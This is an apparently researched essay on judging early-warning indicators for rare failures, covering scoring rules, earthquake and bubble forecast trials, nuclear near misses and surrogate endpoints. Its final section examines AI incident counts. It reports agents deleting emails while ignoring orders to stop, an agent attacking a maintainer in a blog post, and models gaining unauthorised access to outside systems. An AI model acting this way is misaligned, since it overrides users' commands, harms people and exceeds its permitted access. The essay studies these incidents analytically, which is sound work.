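Looking only at disasters also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Suppose two people forecast blackouts for the town with four transformers. The careful forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of a blackout on the 50 evenings with a heat forecast and zero on the other 350. The alarmist says 90 per cent every evening. Ten blackouts follow, all on evenings with a heat forecast, so the careful forecaster's probabilities exactly matched how often blackouts occurred.

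The Brier score measures the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a blackout and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

| Evenings scored | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 with a blackout | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| All 400 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after the problem skilled forecasters face when people judge them only after disasters. One of its examples is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Appeal courts later cleared the scientists but upheld the official's conviction. A fair assessment of the defendants' judgement would also have to include the times when tremors like those before the earthquake were not followed by a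 major one.

A little algebra shows why the alarmist wins. Suppose the true probability of a blackout is p and a forecaster states q. If the town scores every evening, her average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

This penalty is lowest when q = p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the risk they believe is true. Statisticians call such a score "proper". If the town scores only evenings with a blackout, the second term disappears and the penalty is lowest at q = 1, whatever the true risk.

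Giving disasters extra weight doesn't solve the problem. If each evening with a blackout counts ten times, a forecaster who believes the risk is p would do best to report 10p / (10p + 1 − p). Someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent would therefore do best to say 71 per cent.

For a yes-or-no event such as a blackout, the remedy is to score every period with a proper score and equal weight. For events that vary in size, a tester can emphasise extremes through the questions, without selecting the days. For example, a forecaster might state each day the probability that a share index will fall by more than 5, 10 and 15 per cent. The tester scores all three answers every day, including days when the index rises, and ignores smaller falls. The threshold-weighted score extends this to a continuous range of thresholds:

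∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be no higher than z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y.

Lerch and colleagues tested this remedy on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything predictable about each outcome, another always gave the long-run distribution, and a third, the "extremist", shifted the first forecaster's forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations. Lower scores are again better.

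| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% | All outcomes, high thresholds weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster wins only when the test scores just the most extreme 5 per cent of outcomes. The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes highly predictable, the best forecaster won even when only the extreme outcomes were scored.

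Weighted scores can't add information about rare events. In the first set of simulations Lerch and colleagues used to compare scores, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary proper scores at identifying the right forecast.

A tester can safely group periods by what the forecaster said. For example, the town could check whether blackouts occurred on about a fifth of all the evenings with a stated risk of 20 per cent. Grouping periods by outcome is risky even if the tester keeps both groups, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023).

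### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks five ways of testing an indicator. The order is approximate, since a careful backtest can be better evidence than a careless test on other systems.

| Design | What it adds | Biases it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Story about one disaster | A hypothesis | Choice of disaster, indicator and threshold after the event; no count of false alarms |
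| Backtest with matched quiet periods | False alarms | Choice of indicator, threshold and matches with known outcomes; look-ahead; data snooping |
| Split by date | A check of the settings on later data | Knowledge of the later period; repeated tries; dependence on one system's history |
| Test on other systems | A check that the result isn't peculiar to one system | Known outcomes; choice of systems; shocks that hit many systems at once |
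| Prospective test | Outcomes that nobody knows yet | Vague target events; weak benchmarks; unpublished failures; luck when events are few |

The case for VPIN was first based on an account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Andersen and Bondarenko turned it into a backtest that included quiet periods by counting the earlier days on which VPIN had been as high.

Including quiet periods in a test can change whether an indicator appears to work. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. But similar trends appeared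 in the healthy hives, so the indicators could not reliably tell the two groups apart. The table gives the C-statistic for each trend, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest indicator, a falling mean, did best, but ten hives are too few to rule out luck. A study with equal numbers of failures and survivors also can't show an indicator's precision in normal use, because it sets the base rate of failure at 50 per cent.

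*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that market variability rose before every known financial crash it examined, but also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

Splitting the data by date helps if researchers choose every setting on the earlier part and use the later part only once. Earthquake researchers call a test "pseudo-prospective" when they run a model over past data as if the future were unknown. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer model this way against forecasts that older models made in real time. The newer model did better in most periods, but not during swarms, which are clusters of earthquakes without one dominant shock. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because its testers could already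 know which earthquakes had happened. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* describes a "delayed prospective" test, which reduces this advantage by isolating the model from later data.

Testing an indicator on other systems can expose a result that depended on local conditions. An earlier study had proposed the lowest daily temperature as a sign of trouble in beehives, but its C-statistic in the Italian hives was 0.48. Critical slowing down gave a warning in the experiment on a real lake, but *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion from lake records. A review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommends using such signals to generate hypotheses rather than as definitive predictors.

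Even a prospective test can make a trivial indicator look impressive if the benchmark is too weak. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) describes a rule that predicts another earthquake within 21 days and 50 kilometres of each one above a chosen size. The rule uses only the well-known fact that earthquakes have aftershocks, but it does far better than chance if the benchmark for chance shuffles the times of the earthquakes, because shuffling destroys their natural clustering.

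### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Publishing a market forecast can move the market, and keeping it private lets the forecaster rewrite it later. Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried to avoid both problems in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). The group set out to test whether they could identify bubbles before they ended and predict the end dates better than chance. They sealed their forecasts in four steps.

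1. Write the forecast in a document and keep it private.
2. Use a standard program to calculate the document's digital fingerprint, a string of letters and numbers that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Publish the fingerprint in a public archive that records the date.
4. On a date announced in advance, publish all the documents, including the failures, so that anyone can recalculate the fingerprints.

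The promise to publish every forecast matters as much as the fingerprints. Without it, a forecaster could seal many contradictory predictions and reveal only the correct ones.

Each week the group scanned thousands of price series for faster-than-exponential growth, with oscillations that sped up as the bubble neared its end. They fitted a curve with seven adjustable parameters, including the most likely end date. They sealed four forecasts in November and December 2009 and revealed them the following May. The group gave each window in the table a 60 per cent chance of containing the end of the bubble.

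| Asset | Forecast window | What happened | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stalled in the window; an 11% fall came after it | Success |
| European company bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed 1–2 months before the forecast | Bubble had already ended |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window | Success |
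| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, then prices rebounded | Partial success or failure |

The fingerprints prove that the group made these forecasts in advance, but the experiment is weak evidence that the method works. Sornette and colleagues had not defined a successful forecast beforehand, and they acknowledged that a precise definition would have been better. They counted a slowdown in growth as the end of a bubble, so an outsider with the same price chart could reasonably disagree about whether a bubble had ended. For gold, the wider window, which they gave a 90 per cent chance of containing the bubble's end, ran for nearly 11 months and began before the forecast was made.

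The group also did not establish how often chance would produce the same results. If half of all such windows contain something that could be counted as the end of a bubble, someone making four forecasts at random would have a 69 per cent chance of at least two successes.

None of the four bubbles ended in a major crash. The group had chosen to study smaller events because major crashes come only once or twice a decade, too rarely for a test of reasonable length. As in the Berkeley search over versions of VPIN, targeting more common events made testing easier but provided less evidence about crashes.

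After seeing the results, Sornette and colleagues introduced a new "bubble index" and reported that they would have left out the bond forecast if they had used it. Improving a method this way is sensible, but only later forecasts can test the improvement. The group sealed 7 more diagnoses in the second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) and 27 in the third (2010).

### The earthquake forecasting trials

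Earthquake researchers went further by defining the target events and the scoring before their trials began. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), a working group began developing the approach in 2001. Its first trial covered California from 2006 to 2011, and competing teams could use only data from before 2006. The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which runs trials around the world.

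In CSEP's largest trial of daily forecasts, a testing centre in California ran the models, rather than the scientists who built them. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams from five countries submitted their code to the centre, where staff installed it and the programs then ran automatically. Every model received the same earthquake data, and nobody updated the models' parameters during the trial. At midnight each day, the models forecast how many earthquakes of each size would strike in the next 24 hours in each square of a grid, with squares roughly 10 kilometres across.

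Bayona, Serafini and colleagues published the results in August 2026 in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. Twenty-seven models produced 51,625 forecasts between 2007 and 2018, a period in which California had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. The main analysis covers the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of at least that size.

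Whether the models predicted the right number of earthquakes depends on how much variation the test allows. The usual Poisson distribution treats earthquakes as independent. One model expected 678 earthquakes in California, so it would pass only if the actual number was between about 627 and 729. There were 579, so it failed. Only 2 of the 21 models passed with this distribution. But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so the real number varies much more than the Poisson distribution implies. With a distribution that allows for this clustering, 20 of the 21 models passed.

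Fifteen of the 21 models also passed the test on location, and about 95 per cent passed the test on magnitudes. These are real successes, because nobody could adjust the models after seeing the earthquakes. But passing means only that the outcomes were plausible under the forecast. A vague forecast can pass more easily than a precise one, so a model also has to beat a benchmark.

The daily results are more relevant to early warning. Every available model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when three large shocks and a major swarm struck in 2010, 2012 and 2014. After the largest, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, the forecasts stayed too low for the first two days. In the two weeks after the other three events, more than 80 per cent of the models gave daily numbers consistent with the number of earthquakes observed. The models could forecast how a sequence would continue, but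 they gave little warning of the shock that began it. Bayona and colleagues explain that such models generally give a large earthquake a low probability unless seismic activity is already high.

In *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California*, Bayona and Savran report a separate CSEP test of models that combine several earlier forecasts. The benchmark was a fixed map based on where earthquakes had happened before. The combined models had done better in retrospective tests, but in the prospective test none was significantly more informative than the map.

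Two clusters of earthquakes, in 2016 and 2019, seem to explain much of this failure. All the models had assigned such clusters an extremely low probability, and the test's Poisson assumption made the penalty larger. Bayona and Savran therefore began to examine other ways of scoring the forecasts. CSEP keeps the original forecasts, as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) notes, so anyone can apply a new score to them. Researchers can no longer change the forecasts, but if they choose a score after seeing the earthquakes, they may favour one that makes their model look better. A new score therefore needs its own test on earthquakes that have not happened yet.

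## What can be learned from very few failures?

A handful of failures can show that an indicator is better than chance, but they seldom show how good it is. If an indicator caught the only crash in its record, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Researchers can get more data by pooling several systems, counting near misses or using a substitute outcome. Each method assumes that the extra cases resemble the failure of interest, which is not always true.

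### How many events are enough?

If an indicator catches the first crash after its developers fix the threshold, a 95 per cent interval for its true hit rate excludes only values below 2.5 per cent. The chance of catching a single crash equals the hit rate, and the interval leaves out any rate that would give so good a result less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

Even this interval assumes that the crash played no part in choosing the threshold, so it does not apply to the VPIN example.

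An indicator with hit rate H catches all n events with probability Hⁿ. If H were one half, it would catch four in a row 6 per cent of the time and five in a row 3 per cent of the time. Five out of five is therefore the shortest perfect record that shows a hit rate above one half in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Claim about the hit rate | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss | Years needed with no misses, at one event every five years |
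|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 70 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 145 |

The base rate is just as uncertain. One crash in five years is compatible with a true rate of anything from one in 200 years to one every 11 months. With 54 false alarms in five years, VPIN's precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 9 per cent, even if it caught every crash.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons for estimating risk when no failure has happened. After n operations without a particular complication, the upper 95 per cent limit for its risk, p, is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above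 about 3 per cent. Similarly, five years without a crash rule out only rates above about three crashes in five years.

### Pooling across systems

A single country has few currency crises, so economists combine data from many countries. One well-known model, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, uses 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and foreign reserves. Each indicator gives a signal when it is extreme compared with that country's past. The data used to fit the model cover 23 countries between 1970 and April 1995 and include about 70 crises, or three per country.

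Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well this model and two others, all proposed before 1997, would have predicted the 1997 Asian crisis. For the Kaminsky model, they counted an alarm whenever the estimated chance of a crisis within 24 months was above 25 per cent. Each case in the table is one country in one month between May 1995 and December 1996.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis | Total |
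|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The hit rate was 25 per cent and the false alarm rate 15 per cent. A crisis followed 37 per cent of alarms, compared with a base rate of 27 per cent. The model had some predictive value, but it missed most of the months before a crisis, and most of its alarms were false. During 1996 it put the risk below 17 per cent in Thailand and Indonesia, which were about to have crises, and above 30 per cent in Brazil and the Philippines, which were not in crisis by the model's definition.

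Berg and Pattillo report a p-value of 0.014 for this table, but the standard test behind it treats all 460 country-months as independent. They clearly aren't, because a single crisis can cause as many as 20 months to be classed as "pre-crisis". The 122 pre-crisis months could have come from as few as seven countries, all hit by the same regional panic. If the 460 country-months held only as much information as 46 independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.4.

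The other two models did worse. The table compares how well each one predicted which countries would suffer most in 1997.

| Model | Data behind it | Variation in the 1997 ranking explained |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart | Monthly data, 1970–1995 | 28% |
| Frankel and Rose | Yearly data on developing countries, 1970–1996 | 11% (not significant) |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco | The crises of 1994–95 alone | 1% (5% for the best variant) |

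The Sachs model explained 69 per cent of the variation in the crises it was built on. Tornell later made apparently small changes to it and reported good "predictions" of the 1997 crises from the 1994–95 data. But he made those changes after 1997, and other researchers found that the new version predicted the 1998 crises poorly.

Pooling assumes that crises in different countries and decades have similar causes. The Kaminsky model's modest success suggests that the causes are at least partly similar. However, it was the only one of the three designed for forecasting, so its larger sample may not be the reason it did best. A successful pooled model can also become less accurate, because governments and lenders who watch its indicators may act in time to prevent the next crisis.

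### Counting near misses

Engineers who study nuclear accidents have even fewer failures to pool. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore analyses incidents that could have led to an accident. It set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme for this after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, following earlier advice to make more use of operating records.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts score each incident. They mark the failed parts as failed in a computer model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in damage to the reactor core. If some equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the period it lasted, up to a year. An incident that scores at least one in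 a million is usually a "precursor", and one that scores at least one in a thousand is a "significant" precursor.

The most recent significant precursor on that list was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In February 2002 inspectors found that leaking cooling water had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the water. Later that year, staff found that loose paint and debris could have clogged the sump, from which pumps recirculate water after a leak. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gives these probabilities for the most dangerous sequence during the year before the discovery:

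- The lid fails and causes a large leak: 0.03
- Debris clogs the sump: 0.2
- Operators can't restore the flow of water: 0.8

Multiplying them gives 0.0048, or about 1 in 200. Adding the other sequences brings the total to 0.006. The analysts put the chance of a large leak with a sound lid at 0.000005 a year, so the clogged sump alone would have added only a few chances in a million. The two faults were far more dangerous together, as in any cascading failure.

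The result depends heavily on judgement. The NRC analysts used 0.2 for the sump, the geometric mean of a range from 0.1 to 0.4. The ends of that range would put the main sequence at 0.0024 and 0.0096. They estimated the chance of a large leak partly by asking experts how big the cavity had been a year earlier. Across all their alternative assumptions about the sump, the total ranged from a few in a thousand to nearly one in ten.

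Real accidents provide almost no check on such figures. The NRC lists 21 significant precursors between Three Mile Island and the end of 2002, and their estimated probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.11. No US power reactor suffered core damage in that time, as one would expect. But if every estimate had been ten times too low, there would still have been about a 31 per cent chance of no core damage.

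An unweighted count of near misses would also hide most of the information. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. One of the two occurred at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, where a windstorm cut off outside power in August 2020. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the chance of core damage from that event at 0.0008.

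Scoring near misses works only if the model includes the sequence of failures that will cause the next accident. It is also easy to overrate a near miss after an accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The Davis-Besse incident scored 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant. More than two dozen other incidents from before the accident scored at least as high, so Davis-Besse looks like an obvious warning only in hindsight. Engineers could learn from the stuck valve without knowing which plant would fail next, or when.

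### Substitute outcomes

Researchers can also study a more common event in place of the rare one. The engineer with four transformers might count evenings on which any transformer cuts out. Suppose she tries new control software for a second set of 400 evenings. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Evenings with a cut-out | Blackouts | Blackouts per evening with a cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 40 | 10 | 25% |
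| New software | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The new software halves the number of cut-outs, but the ones it prevents would have been harmless. Someone who looked only at cut-outs would conclude that the town was safer.

Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. The classic standard for one comes from *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989). A study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, sets out the standard as four conditions:

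1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the substitute.
3. The substitute and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once the substitute is taken into account, the treatment has no further effect on the true outcome.

With T for the true outcome, S for the substitute and Z for the treatment, the fourth condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The software fails the first condition, and it also fails this one, because the risk of a blackout on an evening with a cut-out depends on which software is running.

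A 2024 guideline on trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The first and fourth conditions require data on the true outcome, which researchers lack when failures are rare. A small study may also find no "further effect" because it has too few failures to detect one.

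A substitute misled doctors in heart medicine. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug suppressed their extra beats. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, which more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

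The trial's result may not apply to other patients either. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

An early-warning indicator can correlate with volatility, and volatility with crashes, without the indicator correlating with crashes. VPIN's success in predicting volatility is therefore weak evidence that it can predict crashes. Simulations need the same scrutiny. They can produce thousands of power-grid or AI-system failures, but these will resemble real failures only if the model fails for the same reasons.

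### Adding prior judgement

When data are scarce, conclusions depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Suppose a system has had no failures in ten trials. If an analyst's prior belief is worth a failures in m earlier trials, the new estimate of the failure rate is

a / (m + 10)

After ten trials without a failure, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior. A common "neutral" prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one failure in two trials to the data, and gives an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent. Another common choice adds half a failure in one trial and gives 4.5 per cent. Adding a record of one failure in 100 trials of a very similar system gives 1/110, or 0.9 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge openly, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting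 estimates. It also warns against using a cautious upper limit in later calculations as if it were an estimate. An exchange that did this after five years without a crash would plan for three crashes in the next five years.

A likelihood ratio can update the odds that an indicator works, just as it updates the odds of a crash after an alarm. Suppose a working indicator would catch 80 per cent of events, while a worthless one, with its alarm on 10 per cent of the time, would catch 10 per cent. Each catch then multiplies the odds that the indicator works by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22.

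| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the event that inspired it | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| One new event caught | 8 | 7% | 47% | 89% |
| One caught, one missed | 1.8 | 2% | 16% | 64% |
| Two new events caught | 64 | 39% | 88% | 98% |

The event that inspired an indicator has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence for or against the indicator. The developers would have chosen something that caught that event whether or not it could predict others. People with different priors may still disagree after one new event, but they can agree on how much it should shift their odds. They should write down their priors before the event, since hindsight can affect those too.

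Several weak signals can provide strong evidence together if they are independent. In the currency test, an alarm multiplied the odds of a crisis by 1.65, raising the probability from 27 to 37 per cent. A second, independent alarm of the same strength would raise it to about 50 per cent. But two indicators calculated from the same country's reserves and exchange rate will often be wrong at the same time, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the risk.

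Showing that an indicator beats a good benchmark takes far more events than showing that it beats chance. Suppose the benchmark raises alarms equally often and catches 60 per cent of events, while the new indicator is thought to catch 80 per cent. Each catch by the new indicator then multiplies the odds that it is better by only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. Someone who starts out 10 per cent confident that it is better would need eight catches in a row to reach even odds. At one event every five years, that would take about 40 years.

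## Do counts of AI incidents warn of worse ones?

Nobody has shown that counts of AI incidents warn of worse ones. The best-known count rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, but it depends on how many people use AI agents and post about them, and on how the agents behave. By June 2026 it had fallen by half. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the count nearly doubled that month.

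### How the Observatory counts incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its staff look for cases of AI "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that users or developers did not intend, and of related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. Many cases involve AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In one, an agent with access to someone's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored several commands to stop.

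Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe the method.

1. Collect posts on X that mention AI, include a word suggesting scheming or shock, and contain an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. Use a cheap language model to discard posts that are clearly irrelevant, keeping the doubtful ones.
3. Use a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post must show a transcript or screenshot in which scheming or something like it is a likelier explanation than an ordinary error.
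4. Leave out experiments, and merge posts about the same incident.

The table shows how many posts survived each stage between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About three-quarters of the incidents (516) had the lowest qualifying score. Thirty scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

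To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. So the model can apply the scale about as well as a person. The test is weaker evidence about false positives, because only about 1 in 200 of the posts that reach the model score 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed 1 in 1,000 posts, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. But these mistakes would increase only as fast as the number of posts, so they can't explain a fivefold rise.

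In August the Observatory released newer figures. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written brief on the same release, adds an average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August. The table shows these with the earlier figures. The second row and most of the daily rates are calculated from the published totals.

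| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | about 340 | 11.3 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) correctly reported that the July count was almost double June's. But June was a low month, and the July count only returned to the level of February and March. The record was set in the 30 days to 7 August, when the count was 13 per cent above that level.

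### What makes the count rise?

The number of incidents in the Observatory's count is the product of four quantities:

incidents counted = agent sessions × misbehaviour per session × share posted on X × share of posts detected

A rise in any of the four raises the count, and very different combinations can give the same count. The combinations in this table are invented, but each produces the 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found between the first month and the last.

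| Explanation | Sessions | Misbehaviour per session | Share posted | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse behaviour | × 1 | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 1 |
| More use | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| A little of everything | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.45 |
| Better behaviour, much more use | × 7 | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |

In the last row, the agents have become safer, yet the count still rises almost fivefold.

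Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out growing interest in the subject as the explanation by counting all posts that passed the first screen. The monthly count rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. The share that qualified as incidents therefore rose about 2.9-fold, which growing interest can't easily explain.

However, people switching from chatbots to agents could explain the rise. A chatbot can mislead its user, but an agent can also delete the user's files, so people who switch have more to complain about and better evidence to post. Several companies released new agents during the study. Much of the rise came after 8 February, and earlier that month Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 with a feature for running teams of agents.

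The counts also depend on people's posting habits. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. The Observatory warns that its figures are probably too low, because someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it is significant and post it. A constant undercount wouldn't distort the trend, but a news story that encouraged more people to post would raise the count even if incidents had not become more common.

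The collection method is less likely to have caused the first rise, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored all the posts with one model. Even with the same model, scores can rise if users learn to attach clearer screenshots.

The later figures are also hard to explain by changes in behaviour alone. The rate at which agents misbehave would have had to halve between early March and June, then double in July. A new model can change behaviour quickly, but what people choose to post can change faster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the rise could come from wider use or changes in reporting, and that their method can't track how prone the models are to scheme.

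Trading volume caused the same difficulty with VPIN. Faster trading raised VPIN even when coin tosses decided which trades counted as buying, and VPIN added almost nothing to forecasts that already included volume and volatility. The equivalent test here would be to forecast serious AI failures from the number of agent sessions, then see whether adding the incident count improves the forecast. Outsiders can't yet do this because the number of agent sessions, unlike the trading volume of a futures contract, is mostly known only to the companies that run them.

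### How the denominator changes the trend

Without the number of sessions, researchers have to divide by something else, and the size of the rise depends on what they choose. All these figures use the Observatory's own monthly totals.

| Incidents divided by | Rise from first month to last |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that mention AI and a negative reaction | 3.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 2.9-fold |
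| Agent sessions | Unknown |

A different denominator can even reverse a trend. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically searches the news for AI incidents and for "hazards", which could plausibly cause harm but haven't yet. A note on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if stories about incidents double from 100 to 200 while all AI stories grow from 10,000 to 40,000, the share falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The other 29,900 additional stories might be about share prices and new products, in which case the lower share would not be evidence that AI had become safer.

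Databases also disagree about what to count.

| Source | What it counts | Recent additions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X with evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 306 in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Many kinds of AI harm, largely from news reports | 148 from May to July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | About 1,270 from mid-July to mid-September 2026 |

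The AI Incident Database figure comes from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. The OECD figure is the difference between two running totals, about 16,358 and about 17,629. The OECD total includes public warnings as well as events. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, is news about the Observatory's July figures, counted as a separate incident.

Automated labelling adds another uncertainty. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers, because the tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

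A count also rises when people search harder. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the serious software flaws that 21 major technology organisations disclose. Before April 2026, the highest monthly total was about 490. That April, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their models to find flaws for others to fix. Disclosures reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

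Epoch AI attributes some of the fivefold rise over three months to flaws becoming easier to find, and says that greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed. The software itself is very unlikely to have become five times as faulty in that time. It may even be safer, because its makers can fix the flaws they now know about.

AI incidents can come to light in the same way. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so a count by date of discovery would show a jump in July, three months after the incidents began. Unlike most incident counts, the review has a known denominator. Six runs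 were affected, or about 1 in 23,500.

### The seven indicators and the warning levels

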